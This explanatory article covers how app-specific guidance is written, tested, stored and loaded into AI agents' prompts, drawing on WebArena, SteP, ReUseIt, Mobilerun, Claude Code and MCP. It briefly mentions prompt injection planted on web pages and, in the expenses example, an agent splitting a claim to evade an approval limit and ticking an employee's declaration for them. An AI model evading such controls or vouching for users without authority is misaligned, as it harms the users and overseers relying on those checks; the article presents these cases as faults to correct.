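# App-specific guidance in AI agent prompts: writing, testing and overseeing it

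## What app-specific guidance is

App-specific guidance is a set of written instructions or facts about one website or application that someone adds to an AI agent's prompt when the agent works there. One line might be the menu path to a sales report, and another might be a warning that a certain button sends an email immediately. The person who asked for the report seldom sees this guidance, but it can determine whether the agent finds the report, which dates the report covers and what happens when something goes wrong.

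OpenAI published an early and unusually complete example in January 2025, alongside Computer-Using Agent, a model that operates a browser by looking at screenshots and moving a virtual mouse. The company tested the model on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of a web shop, the shop's admin panel, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map, and wrote a different prompt for each website. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) contains five sample prompts. The admin-panel sample has a one-question task about the best-selling product of 2022, followed by ten tips on using the panel and a block of rules for phrasing the answer.

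### How an agent works, and where it gets stuck

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides each turn of the loop into perception, reasoning and action. The program takes a screenshot and gives it to the model. The model works through the next step in words, using current and earlier screenshots and its past actions, and then outputs an action, such as a click at a point on the screen, a scroll or typing. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs the user. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also covers agents that read a page's underlying code instead of its image, and agents that act by writing small programs.

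The model retains nothing between steps, so everything it needs must be in the prompt, which is all the text and images it receives at each step. *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a web agent's prompt. A general instruction covers the job, the permitted actions and the output format. It is followed by the current goal, a record of past interactions and the latest observation of the page. The record and the observation take up most of the space; in the paper's agent, observations averaged about 2,900 tokens (word fragments) per step. Guidance for a site is often a few lines in the middle of the prompt.

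A model that reasons well may still not know where a particular company put its refund button. *SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) found that worked examples helped agents on simplified pages whose elements had no aria-labels, the hidden names that screen readers use. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) lists app-specific visual conventions and icon meanings among the challenges that remained after tests on Android apps. OpenAI's model resorted to trial and error on interfaces it had rarely seen in training, and OpenAI reported four successes in ten attempts at a formatting task in an online HTML editor. Apps also use their own terms. WebArena's forum site calls a "subreddit" a "forum", and WebArena's shop marks an order "processing" where a task may ask about orders "out of delivery".

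Many of these difficulties have eased since. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where it spends roughly 40 minutes on a task. But Excel is far better documented than a hospital's booking system. Better models will find more menus unaided, but they still cannot deduce which of two identical-looking accounts is live, or that the export function stopped working in the spring.

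### Where guidance ends and other text begins

The general system prompt is text that the product's operator places before the conversation. It applies in every application the agent uses, and typically covers the agent's role, its tone and what it must refuse. App-specific guidance covers a single application, and a trigger such as a matching web address usually loads it.

Tool descriptions explain the agent's own controls. For instance, the prompt template that Sodhi and colleagues used describes a typing action that presses Enter afterwards unless the model switches this off. The action works this way on every site, whereas a note that one shop's search box ignores Enter would be app-specific guidance.

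The distinction between app-specific guidance and the website's own text matters most for safety. A help page may contain the same sentence as a good tip, but that sentence reaches the model as a tool result (the output of an action), written by whoever controls the page or can post a review on it. The model can therefore have reason to follow the sentence in the guidance but be suspicious of it on the page. OpenAI designed its model to identify and ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants on a page to redirect the agent.

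Text is app-specific guidance if it concerns one application and comes from someone on the agent's side rather than from the page. Its position in the prompt is not enough to identify it, since OpenAI's WebArena tips are in the same block as the task.

### Tips for one admin panel

OpenAI says it used per-website prompts to help where the model lacked knowledge of a site and to convey the expected response format. It does not explain each tip, but readers can infer a particular mistake from most of them.

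One tip concerns a list in the reports section that looks like a dropdown menu but is a selection box that stays open, where a click only highlights the choice. An agent that expects the menu to close may conclude that its click missed and click again, possibly for the rest of its run. Another tip gives the steps for producing a report: pick the type under REPORTS, set the options, and click "Show Report". The last click is easy to omit. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, recorded a GPT-5.5 agent that entered the dates for a February sales report and stopped without running it, in a trial that supplied written guidance.

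Products in the panel have attributes such as size and color. If a task calls for a value that does not exist yet, the agent has to leave the product's page and add the value under STORES > Attributes > Product. Without that tip, it could search the product form indefinitely. Another kind of tip supplies a fact. The site has operated since 2022, so a report on its entire history can start on January 1 of that year. Otherwise the agent might guess a start date and leave out part of the record. A third tip prohibits exporting or downloading files because it will not work.

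That last tip probably describes OpenAI's test setup more than the shop software, and the other samples contain similar lines. The map prompt directs the model to look for lesser-known places in Pittsburgh, which suits WebArena's tasks but is poor advice for using maps in general. The GitLab prompt includes the agent's user name, and the shopping prompt forbids sending an email when the task is only to draft one. The samples list directions, facts, assumptions about the task and limits on action together, without separating them. The tip about reports appears twice, word for word, in the admin-panel sample, so the editing was evidently light.

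### Why the score does not measure the tips

With these prompts, the model completed 58.1% of WebArena's tasks. In OpenAI's comparison, the best earlier web-browsing agent completed 57.1% and people completed 78.2%. The tips may have contributed to the model's result, but the published figures don't show how much.

One reason is that the same prompts specified the answer format. OpenAI told the model to wrap its answer in a set marker, keep it as short as possible and reply "N/A" if a task was impossible; the map prompt even required "5km" with no space. These details directly affect the score. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's scoring, requires some answers to match a reference exactly and others only to contain it, and has a second language model judge the rest for equivalent meaning. *WebArena* (2023) also includes deliberately impossible tasks, where much of the task is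 knowing the expected reply. Gan and colleagues had people recheck failed runs, which raised success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The automatic scorer had missed these successes partly because of strict formatting. A format rule could plausibly add more than the single point that separated OpenAI from its nearest rival, without changing anything the agent does in the browser.

The prompts also ordered the model to keep going and not to ask the user questions. (For OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, OpenAI went further and waived the need for permission to act.)

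Measuring the effect of the tips alone would require an ablation, in which the same agent does the same tasks with the tips removed and the format rules kept. OpenAI reports no such run. It did test the model on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live sites such as Amazon, giving it only the questions, and the model scored 87%. But WebVoyager's tasks are different and mostly simpler, so the gap between the two scores can't be used to measure the effect of guidance.

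The closest thing to a comparison is a small one in OpenAI's announcement. The model was asked to find a London concert hall on tagvenue.com. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts when the request included a hint to check the filters section, and in three of ten without the hint. The result is encouraging, but ten attempts is a small sample, and only the request with the hint gave an end time for the booking, so the improvement can't be attributed to the hint alone.

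Later models no longer need such tips to pass OpenAI's 2025 score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports 68.0% on WebArena, well above that score, with general-purpose prompts, and contrasts these with the website-specific prompts that many top systems use. Because the model is newer, tips may still have been useful in 2025.

### The SteP paper

OpenAI credits the idea to "the step paper", *SteP: Stacked LLM Policies for Web Actions*, by Sodhi and colleagues at ASAPP. They thought that a single prompt covering every task on every site would grow too long for a model to use well, so they used separate prompts, called "policies", each with its own instructions and examples for one kind of subtask. They wrote 14 policies by hand for WebArena.

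The policies work as a stack. At each step, the policy on top acts on the page, calls another policy (which then goes on top), or finishes and returns its result to the policy below. For example, a list-searching policy finds every change a programmer made across several code repositories by going through the repositories and calling a second copy of itself to search within each.

SteP's wording is close to what OpenAI later used. Under its policy for finding an order, the agent must go to SALES, then Orders, clear any old filters, and use the Filter button instead of the search bar. In the map policy, the agent must type out "Carnegie Mellon University" because the search box cannot handle the abbreviation "CMU". Both SteP's forum policy and OpenAI's forum prompt direct the agent to an alphabetical list of forums.

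SteP raised success on WebArena to 33.5%, from a previous best of 14.9% for GPT-4 agents. Yang and colleagues reran SteP and WebArena's original agent on the same version of GPT-4 and got 33.3% and 16.5%, so a newer version of the model does not explain the gain. Success also depended on how the model received the text. When Sodhi and colleagues joined the instructions and examples into one prompt of up to 8,000 tokens, success was only 23%, and on some tasks the longer prompt did worse than a shorter one.

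The 33.5% is an imperfect measure of what guidance can do, because the researchers decided which policies to write by grouping the benchmark's own tasks. A few lines fit individual test questions, such as one about directions to the Social Security office in Pittsburgh. A deployer writing for real users has no list of the tasks the agent will face. Yang and colleagues also found that adding SteP's strategies to a stronger agent lowered its success rate from 43.1% to 41.1%, in one case because the alphabetical-list instruction kept steering it away from the right forum.

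*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) soon beat SteP's record by 7.6% in relative terms, using procedures drawn automatically from past runs. But the practice of giving agents app-specific guidance spread. Andreux and colleagues gave their own WebArena agent short prompts for each category of site, "loosely inspired" by OpenAI's.

### Who writes it and who lives with it

In OpenAI's test, one company trained the model, wrote the tips and ran the browser, and benchmark questions took the place of a user. In products, different parties fill these roles. The model developer trains the model, including teaching it how much authority to give text from different sources. The deployer, the company or person that sets up the agent for use, normally decides what guidance it receives. The application owner runs the website and can rearrange its menus without knowing that any guidance exists. The user asks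 for the work and is affected by the result.

Changing the guidance takes almost no effort. In SteP, adding a policy requires a prompt and a short description but no change to the code, so a company's code checks may never cover it. Small edits can still matter. Andreux and colleagues saw accuracy shift by 5–10% after minor changes to prompt wording, and an edit to the guidance affects every session in which the agent opens that application.

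If the owner imports older orders from a previous system and nobody updates the tip that the shop has operated since 2022, every "all-time" report will still begin in January 2022. The totals will be too low, and the agent will present them as complete. Artificial Analysis found that agents' own reports usually do not show the errors the agents make. The user, who typed one question and never saw the ten tips that went with it, has no reason to look for the missing years.

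## Choosing an author and writing the text

Whether anyone corrects the outdated tip about 2022 depends largely on who wrote it. Staff at the shop would probably hear that a colleague had imported the older orders, but an outside researcher would not, nor would an agent that had only used the reports page.

### Five possible authors

The model developer's product staff see how the model fails across many users, and they can justify the effort of covering popular sites. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the help page for its browser extension, lists built-in knowledge of Slack, Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Docs and GitHub. Anthropic does not specify whether this knowledge comes from training or from added text. Product staff want the agent to work for as many customers as possible, but they know nothing about an individual customer's approval rules. An error in their text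 reaches everyone, and only the developer can remove it. A deployer who notices the error can report it or add a line that contradicts it.

The deployer's staff know which of two accounts is live, who has to approve a purchase and what went wrong last quarter. Agent Skills, a documentation site for skills, recommends building on material like this, including incident reports, operating procedures and the corrections people make while working with an agent. A skill is a related kind of text, a folder of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it, and it often covers a type of work instead of a site. The deployer can fix a mistake the same day, but its interests can differ from the user's. An employer that writes guidance for an expenses site saves money whenever an employee claims too little, and the employee can't correct a line that only the agent sees.

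The application's owner knows what every button does, including the ones no agent has tried, and knows about a redesign before it happens. Owners also have a reason to write the guidance. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* addresses companies that connect their software to Claude, and lists the problems they can expect without skills, such as support tickets and users who blame the connector when the real problem is missing guidance. But owners also want sales, so a hotel's file explaining its booking form could steer the agent toward the more expensive room. A deployer that keeps its own copy of the text can edit that out.

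Volunteers write guidance for sites that nobody is paid to cover. Each knows the site from one account, in one language and on one subscription plan. Most presumably want their own tasks to work, but the maintainers of a public collection can't be sure of that. They can reject a contribution, but checking it properly may require an account on the site. Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, lets anyone enter a site and a task in its public catalog, Browse.sh, which then generates and publishes a skill. Skills from partner companies carry a verified badge, which helps readers tell where a skill came from, but a partner's skill can still favor the partner.

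Agents can also write guidance after a task is finished. In *Web Agents That Actually Learn*, Zunic describes how this works at Browser Use, a browser-agent company where he is chief technology officer. A second agent reads the record of a completed run and extracts what a later agent would need to do the same task in one to three calls. One skill written this way covers Duo, a login check that many university students face. The first agent made eight extra calls on a screen about trusting the device before it found that one button had a stable internal name. The second agent turned this into a recipe, so 254 later agents did not have to work it out again.

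After using a skill, other agents vote it up or down and give a written reason, which the second agent uses to edit the text. The system retires a skill if its score drops below −3. An agent has nothing to sell, but its operators give it a goal, which at both Browser Use and Browserbase is a shorter or cheaper run.

### Should people write it by hand?

Browser Use's *Browser Harness* is an open-source tool that lets a coding agent operate the user's own Chrome browser. In the introductory notes for version 0.1.8, Browser Use asked contributors not to write site files by hand. It asked them to run a task and let the agent record what it learned, because agent-generated files "reflect what actually works in the browser". In the shorter notes for version 0.1.14 of *Browser Harness* (2026), released on November 24, Browser Use welcomed agent-generated site files and didn't mention handwritten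 ones.

The rule exists because people describe a site from memory and leave out what they do without thinking. On Google Flights, for example, typing a city and pressing Enter does nothing. The user has to wait for a list of suggestions and click one. Few people would think to write that down, but an agent that has just wasted several steps on it has a record of the failure.

In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic argues more broadly that developers should stop building in advance what a model can write when it needs it. He describes an agent that found no function for uploading files and wrote one mid-task. When a 12 MB file exceeded a limit of about 10 MB, the agent read the error and sent the file in pieces.

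An agent sees an error message when an upload fails, but it usually sees a confirmation page when it breaches company policy. Suppose an agent finds that the expenses site rejects a $700 claim without an approval number but accepts two claims of $350. If it writes this down, the next agent will read it as the recommended method. A green tick after clicking "Submit" also doesn't show whether anyone can withdraw the claim, and a run in March is little evidence of what happens at year-end or to a contractor's claim.

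Agent Skills gives two technical examples in which an agent gets a plausible but wrong answer. In one, a database keeps deactivated accounts in the table of users, so a query without the right filter counts them too. In the other, a status page reports success even when the database behind it is down. Someone who knows the system has to supply the correction. Votes from other agents won't replace that person, because those agents see the same plausible answer.

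Both camps warn against asking a model to write a skill from general knowledge, which tends to produce advice like "handle errors appropriately". Agent Skills suggests doing a real task with an agent, then extracting the steps that worked and the corrections the person made. Other methods start with people's own actions. Anthropic's extension can record a user's steps and repeat them, though only in its older side panel. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes human browsing as a source of reusable skills.

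People also don't reliably write down the rules that only they know. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,303 context files, a related kind of text that gives coding agents standing instructions for one code repository. Of the files analyzed for content, 75.9% covered test procedures and only 14.8% covered security.

Browser Use itself is cautious about loading what agents write. In April 2026, the instructions in its *browser-harness* had the agent search the site files before trying anything else. In a later version, the agent ignores those files unless the user changes a setting.

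For most deployers, it is probably best to have an agent draft the navigation instructions from real runs, including failed ones, and to have a person who knows the business add the rules and exceptions and identify the irreversible steps.

### What people wrote in the ReUseIt study

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) examined how people guide a web agent that has failed. Six people at a large company, all daily users of language models, took part. Each reviewed three failed tasks, using a screen recording and the plan the agent had followed, and then edited the plan. The study's six tasks were searches for flights, housing, pets to adopt, product prices, research papers and news. Participants spent about 15 minutes finding the faults and another 15 writing corrections. One said they could have done the task themselves in that time.

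Their edits fell into five groups:

- more specific instructions
- complex instructions split into clear steps
- checks after critical actions, with an alternative if a check failed
- lists of the actions available on the page and what they do
- tips for pop-ups, page changes and other common problems

The researchers then ran the agent with the edited plans, and its average success rate rose from 68.1% to 73.5%, a small gain for half an hour's work. Liu and colleagues associate the best results with splitting instructions into steps, listing available actions and adding recovery tips.

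That link is weak because participants edited different tasks, and some tasks were much easier than others. With the unedited plans, the agent succeeded in 80% of housing searches but only 42.5% of flight searches. Comparing people who edited the same tasks is fairer. Of the three participants who worked on housing, pets and papers, the two who listed available actions reached success rates of 88.9% and 80.0%, while the third, who added detail and split up the steps, reached 68.9%. Of the three who worked on flights, prices and news, the one who combined detail, checks and recovery tips reached 75.0%, the one who added only detail reached 70.0%, and the one who added only checks reached 58.3%. These results are weak evidence, from only six people, that it helps to tell the agent what it can do and how to recover.

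Liu and colleagues also built a system that writes the guidance itself. It runs a task and several variations five times each, then turns the failures into checks and the successes into fallback steps. On the same six tasks, these workflows reached a success rate of 86.5%, well above the plans that people had edited. Nine participants, four of them from the first study, then reviewed the workflows and chose to edit four of the six. The edited workflows averaged 87.0%, which understates what the edits added because it leaves out the two tasks nobody edited. On flight search, where the agent's own workflow was weakest, the edits raised success from 67.5% to 76.7%.

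The study also supports the concern about relying on one successful run. On a separate set of 15 tasks, an agent given the record of a successful run completed 41.4%, compared with 70.1% for an agent given a full workflow. Removing the workflow's fallback steps while keeping its checks and retries lowered the rate to 50.1%. An author who adds a check should therefore also write what to do when it fails.

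The agent ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than current ones, so the size of these gains may differ with current models. All six tasks in the two user studies were searches, where a mistake does little harm, so the results can't show whether agent-written guidance is safe on a page that moves money.

### What to include and what to leave out

A useful test from Agent Skills is to keep a line only if the agent would get something wrong without it. Mobilerun, a tool for phone agents, applies a similar rule to its "app cards", the guides it loads when an agent opens a particular app. It recommends covering navigation, search syntax and common pitfalls, and advises against describing every feature or explaining how to tap and swipe. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gives some support for leaving out general advice, as it found no measurable gain in correctness from generic context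 files in three code repositories.

*Agent behavior*, part of the documentation for AskUI's software-testing agents, describes a file that covers the application's main areas, screen names, unusual controls and any destructive action that is easy to trigger. The file also explains signs of state. In AskUI's example, a green dot means that the user is signed in and a red one means that the session has expired. Signs like these are easy to leave out because people read them without noticing, but an agent that doesn't know what they mean can't tell whether its last action worked.

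AskUI's pattern for a rule about behavior has three parts: what the agent sees when the rule applies, what it should do, and which wrong approach it should avoid. The right amount of detail depends on how much harm an error would do. Anthropic says an agent needs exact instructions for a fragile operation but only a general direction for a forgiving one. On an expenses site, the agent needs the exact sequence of steps for the final submission but not for a search for last month's claims.

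Some details go out of date quickly. Browser Use bans pixel coordinates from site files because they break when the window size, zoom or layout changes. It asks instead for a description of how to find a button, for example by its visible text or a stable label in the page's code. Mobilerun advises leaving out anything specific to one version of an app. Spending limits, staff names and temporary faults also go out of date, so a line that includes one should give the date somebody last checked it.

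An up-to-date detail can also be wrong for a particular user. Mobilerun's Gmail example has the agent swipe right to archive an email and left to delete it. Gmail lets users change what each swipe does, so on some phones an agent following the example will delete a message it was supposed to archive.

It is harder to decide whether guidance should include the private addresses through which a page fetches its data. Browser Use encourages agents to record these addresses because using them can be ten times faster than reading the page. Browserbase's skill for Craigslist uses one, and the cost of a search fell from about $0.22 to $0.12. But a site's owner has not promised to keep a private address working. An agent that uses one to change something may also bypass a warning that the page would have shown, so private addresses are easier to justify for reading data than for changing it.

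The text should never contain passwords, login tokens or personal data. Browser Use has a separate model check each skill for these before saving it, because all users' agents share the same skills.

Authors also need to delete outdated guidance. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that context files change mostly through small additions and seldom through deletions. If guidance for websites grows the same way, old warnings will stay in the text long after the site's owner has fixed the fault.

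### Five kinds of line

It helps to sort a draft by what each line does, because the checks are different.

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Settled" means that the employee has received the money. | Compare it with the application or ask the owner. |
| Procedure | Choose a category, then attach the receipt. | Run it. |
| Prohibition | Do not delete a rejected claim. | Ask what harm it prevents and which legitimate tasks it blocks. |
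| Permission | Accept the site's terms for the user. | Find out who can give this permission and whether they did. |
| Preference | Choose the cheapest refundable fare. | Ask whose preference it is and whether the user knows. |

A broken procedure usually makes the agent fail, and an excessive prohibition makes it stop, so someone has a reason to investigate. A wrong fact can go unnoticed for longer, but anyone with access to the application can check it. A deployer can also back up a prohibition with code. For example, Si's *browser-harness*, a third-party package built on Browser Use's tool, blocks changes on banking, email, internal and admin pages by default.

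Permissions need more scrutiny because they remove a point at which the agent would have stopped. If a permission is wrong, the agent continues without interruption when it should have stopped. The author may also have no right to give the permission. A deployer can allow an agent to use the company's account, but it can't consent to a contract on a customer's behalf. In AskUI's product, a deployer's rules come last in the system prompt and take precedence over built-in instructions, such as the limit of two attempts per step. A careless line there can lift a restriction the vendor added deliberately.

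Preferences are hard to catch because the task looks successful whichever option the agent picks. A user who asked for a hotel gets a hotel and never sees the cheaper one that the agent passed over. Some preferences are harmless and spare the user from having to answer a question. Whoever approves a preference should be able to explain why the user would want it.

Lines that look like other kinds of guidance can contain permissions or preferences. "Click Accept, then Continue" reads like a procedure but contains a permission. The Duo recipe contains a preference because it has the agent click a button with the internal name "dont-trust-browser-button", which declines to have the site remember the device. That is the cautious choice, but a student might have wanted the device remembered. An author should split such a line in two, so that a reviewer can accept the directions and question the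 permission or preference.

### A guide for an expenses site

Suppose a company wants its agent to help employees use Penfold, an invented site for expense claims. Someone in the finance team writes this first draft, partly from an agent's notes:

1. To start a claim, open My Expenses and click "New claim".
2. Add a separate item for each receipt.
3. Enter the amount in the currency on the receipt. Penfold converts it.
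4. Choose the category before attaching the receipt, because changing the category removes the attachment.
5. To save a draft, click the element with the ID `btn-4471`.
6. Be careful with large claims.
7. "Approved" means that the manager has agreed. "Settled" means that the employee has received the money.
8. Nobody can edit or withdraw a claim after submission.
9. When Penfold asks for a declaration that the claim is accurate, tick the box and submit.
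10. Use the short form unless the claim includes mileage.

Most of this is good. The line on categories includes the reason for it, which helps the agent if the user changes their mind halfway through. The line on withdrawal states a fact that one successful run would not reveal. The short form is a preference, but it is harmless if both forms lead to the same payment, which finance can confirm.

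The instruction for saving a draft worked when the agent recorded it. Penfold has since rebuilt the page, and the button has a new ID. If the old ID no longer exists, the agent will waste a few steps. If Penfold has reused it for another button, the agent could submit an unfinished claim that nobody can withdraw. Not every ID is unreliable (the Duo button's was stable), but one that ends in an arbitrary number probably is. The corrected line uses the visible label, a sign of success and a fallback:

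> To save a draft, click "Save draft" below the form and check that "Draft saved" appears. If you can't find the button, stop and tell the user. Do not click "Submit" instead.

"Be careful with large claims" gives the agent nothing to do. It might ask about every claim over $50, or check the arithmetic twice and carry on. The author has to go back to finance and find out what the worry was. Here, it was a rule about approval:

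> A claim over $500 needs an approval number. If the user has not given one, save a draft and ask for the number. Do not invent one or split the claim to stay under the limit.

The last sentence rules out the shortcut that an agent might discover by itself and record as a success.

The line about the declaration is the most serious problem, although it would improve the agent's completion rate. The declaration is a statement by the employee, who may face discipline if it is false. The employee asked for help with a form and did not authorize the agent to vouch for it, and the finance team can't give that authorization for them. Browser Use's later instructions take a similar approach to logins: the agent may use a sign-in that is already active, but must stop for passwords, consent or an unclear choice of account. The corrected line makes the agent stop as well:

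> When the declaration appears, stop. Show the user each amount, date and category, and the total. Ask the user to tick the declaration and submit the claim themselves.

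## Delivering the guidance to the model

The corrected line about the declaration protects the employee only if it is in the agent's prompt when the declaration appears. That depends on what triggers loading, where in the prompt the text goes, where the deployer stores it, and who can change it without a new software release. These choices affect one another. For example, a guide near the start of the prompt is more likely to stay there through a long task, but it costs more to replace when the agent moves to another site.

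### What triggers loading

If a deployer has only two or three applications, a program can reasonably add every guide to every prompt. With 50, each prompt would contain instructions for 49 applications that the agent isn't using. SteP's poor results with one combined prompt suggest that the agent would then follow the relevant instructions less reliably, though those results came from an older model.

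A more selective program checks which application is open and loads the matching guide. The check is ordinary code, so it gives the same result every time, and a developer can test it without running a model. But it needs an identifier for the application, such as the package name Android gives each app. A phone agent that relies on package names can recognize Chrome but not the website open in it. On the web, a Penfold form embedded in a company portal may have the portal's address, so a check based on the address could miss it.

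Alternatively, the model can read a short description of each guide and open one when the task seems to call for it. This suits guidance that isn't tied to an address, such as how to reconcile two reports, but it works only if the model recognizes when a guide is needed. Some products also let the user call up a guide by name, which only helps users who know the guide exists.

### Mobilerun's app cards

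Mobilerun's *App Instruction Cards* describes how Mobilerun uses an app's package name to choose which guidance to load. When the agent opens Gmail, Mobilerun detects the app in the foreground and gets its package name, `com.google.android.gm`. It looks up the name in `app_cards.json`, which pairs each package with a text file, in this case `gmail.md`. Mobilerun loads the text in the background, keeps a copy in memory and adds it to the prompt of an agent called the Manager.

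Mobilerun's *Architecture* describes how the Manager works with a second agent, the Executor. The Manager makes a plan and sets a subgoal, the Executor acts on the screen, for example by tapping, and the Manager checks the result before planning again. Mobilerun's *Prompt Templates* lists the slots that the program fills in each agent's prompt. The card goes into the Manager's system prompt, in a slot that stays empty if the app has no card. The Executor's slots include the plan, the subgoal and the elements on the screen, but not the card.

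The guidance therefore reaches the Executor only through the Manager. Suppose Penfold had an Android app, and its card warned that nobody can withdraw a submitted claim. The Manager would have to include that warning in the plan or the subgoal. If the subgoal were only "finish the claim", the Executor would choose between "Save draft" and "Submit" without having seen the warning. This arrangement works well for directions, which the planner needs most, but a prohibition on one button is more useful to the agent that does the tapping. Mobilerun lets developers replace the Executor's template and fill it with their own variables, so a deployer could repeat the few critical warnings there.

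Two settings can keep a card out of the prompt. Mobilerun turns cards on by default, but its *Configuration* shows that the mode with a Manager is off by default. In the default mode, a single agent acts directly, without a card. The other setting is the Manager's template, which a developer can replace. If the new template lacks the slot for the card, Mobilerun could load the card and record this in the log while the model receives none of the text.

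### Claude in Chrome, version 1.0.56

*Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026) describes Anthropic's browser agent, a Chrome extension, based on an outsider's reading of that one version's source code. When the user typed a request, the extension loaded its system prompt from a server configuration and appended the user's operating system, the addresses and titles of the open tabs, and any domain-specific skills.

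Because the skills were part of the system prompt, the model had reason to give them high authority. sshh12 doesn't reproduce a skill or explain how the extension matched skills to sites. In sshh12's account, the extension builds the system prompt before the agent's loop starts, and only the information about tabs changes during the loop. If nothing else changed, an agent that started in Gmail and moved to Slack would have worked there without a Slack skill until the user's next message.

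Anthropic's help pages describe Claude's knowledge of particular sites but not how it reaches the model. On the current page, Anthropic says that a simple command like "schedule a meeting" works without step-by-step instructions, and that it keeps expanding this knowledge. In *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, a page from the beta period, Anthropic says Claude knows that "Archive" in Gmail removes an email from the inbox. A model could learn this from training, but the domain-specific skills in sshh12's account suggest that the extension supplied at least some of its site knowledge as text.

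The product has changed since March. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the panel now runs the same kind of session as Cowork, the company's product for longer, multi-step work. The announcement doesn't mention domain-specific skills, so the design of version 1.0.56 may no longer apply. It also says that users' own skills now work in the browser. During the beta, the extension had no connection to MCP servers or to the other extended features of Anthropic's chat product. Now an employer's skill for an expenses site can be in the same session as any guidance Anthropic supplies, and the two may conflict.

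### Skills, context files and MCP servers

Official documentation covers three other routes, which carry skills, context files and the text that an MCP server sends. This material is related to app-specific guidance but is not the same thing. The MCP text is mostly about the server's tools, not the buttons on a page.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model a one-line description of each skill at the start of a session. These descriptions take up about 450 tokens in Anthropic's illustration of a typical session. The full skill loads when Claude judges it relevant or the user types its name. Anthropic points out that even a long skill takes up almost no context until then. According to a copy of the documentation on SkillsMP, a catalog of skills, the full text enters the conversation as one message, rather than as part of the system prompt, and stays there for the session.

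Claude Code loads context files without waiting for the model to decide. At launch it collects every CLAUDE.md file from the working folder and the folders above it and joins them, broadest first. Files in subfolders load later, when Claude reads something in those folders. Claude Code delivers the text as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that Claude tries to follow it but may not comply strictly, especially if the text is vague. A developer who wants the text to have the authority of the system prompt has to add it there with a special option at every launch.

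An MCP server can send a short text in a field called "instructions". The protocol lets the client, the program that connects the agent to the server, decide where the text goes in the prompt. According to *Server Instructions in Practice*, on the community site modelcontextprotocol.info, versions of the specification up to November 2025 call the text a "hint" that the client may add to the system prompt. The official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommends putting it in the system prompt because instructions elsewhere are more likely to get lost among other messages.

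In July 2026, this field became less certain to reach the client. Until then, a server sent its instructions in the handshake that opened every connection. The new version of the protocol removes the handshake and puts the instructions in the reply to a separate, optional request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that doesn't send the request won't receive the instructions, so a server's owner can't rely on them for an important warning. The warning would be safer in the tool's description or in code that refuses the dangerous call.

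A guide's message role can also lead the model to treat it as untrusted. If an agent opens the guide with an ordinary file-reading tool, as agents using Browser Harness can, the text arrives as a tool result, like the text of a web page. A deployer who delivers guidance this way should name the source folder in the system prompt and state there that the model may rely on the guidance.

### Storage and control

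The place where a deployer stores the text largely determines who can change it. Nobody on this list has to release new software first:

| Text | Where it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilerun app card | A local folder, a server, or both | Anyone who can edit the folder or the server's files |
| System prompt of Claude in Chrome 1.0.56 | Server configuration | Anthropic |
| Skill in Claude Code | A personal, project or company folder | The user, the project's contributors or the company's administrators |
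| Context file in Claude Code | The repository, the user's own folder or a company-managed location | The same three groups |
| MCP instructions | The MCP server | Whoever runs the server, often the application's owner |

Quick changes are useful when a site's owner redesigns a page overnight. But they can also change the agent's behavior without changing its version number, and the person making them may not work for the deployer. If a company approves an MCP server in May, its approval covers only the instructions the server's operator was sending then.

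The routes also differ in whether users can exclude the text. Someone working in a large code repository can exclude another team's CLAUDE.md files, but Anthropic doesn't let them use individual settings to exclude a file that their company manages.

A correction can take time to reach a running agent. Mobilerun keeps cards in memory, so a running program may continue using the old text after someone edits the file. An MCP server can specify how long clients may keep its reply, which is an hour in the specification's example. Changes to skills can arrive faster because Anthropic's Claude Code watches the skill folders. For a dangerous error, such as a line that directs the agent to the wrong button, restarting the sessions is safer than assuming the new text has reached them.

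### What a guide costs

The model rereads the entire prompt at every step, so even a short guide can add many input tokens over a long task. A 600-token guide in a 50-step task adds 50 × 600 = 30,000 input tokens.

Prompt caching can make rereading the guide cheap. The provider keeps its processed copy of the start of a prompt and reuses it if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a cached token is billed at 10% of the full price. The first read of the guide is therefore billed as 600 tokens and each of the other 49 as 60, for a total equivalent to 3,540 full-price tokens, ignoring any charge for writing to the cache.

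A guide can save more than it costs by preventing one wasted step late in the task. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes up 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so the history might reach 40,000 tokens after 30 steps. Rereading that history from the cache costs the equivalent of 4,000 tokens at full price, and the new screenshot adds at least another 1,000. The wasted step therefore costs more than 5,000 tokens, compared with 3,540 for the guide over the whole task.

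When the program replaces a guide, the provider can reuse its copy only up to the first difference between the old prompt and the new one, because the model's processing of each word depends on all the text before it. Suppose the guide for Penfold is near the start of the prompt, ahead of those 40,000 tokens of history. The agent goes to a webmail site to find a receipt, and the program swaps Penfold's guide for the webmail guide. The provider then has to process all 40,000 tokens of history again at full price, even though the history hasn't changed. The swap adds the price of 36,000 full-price tokens to that step, about ten times what the guide costs over the whole task.

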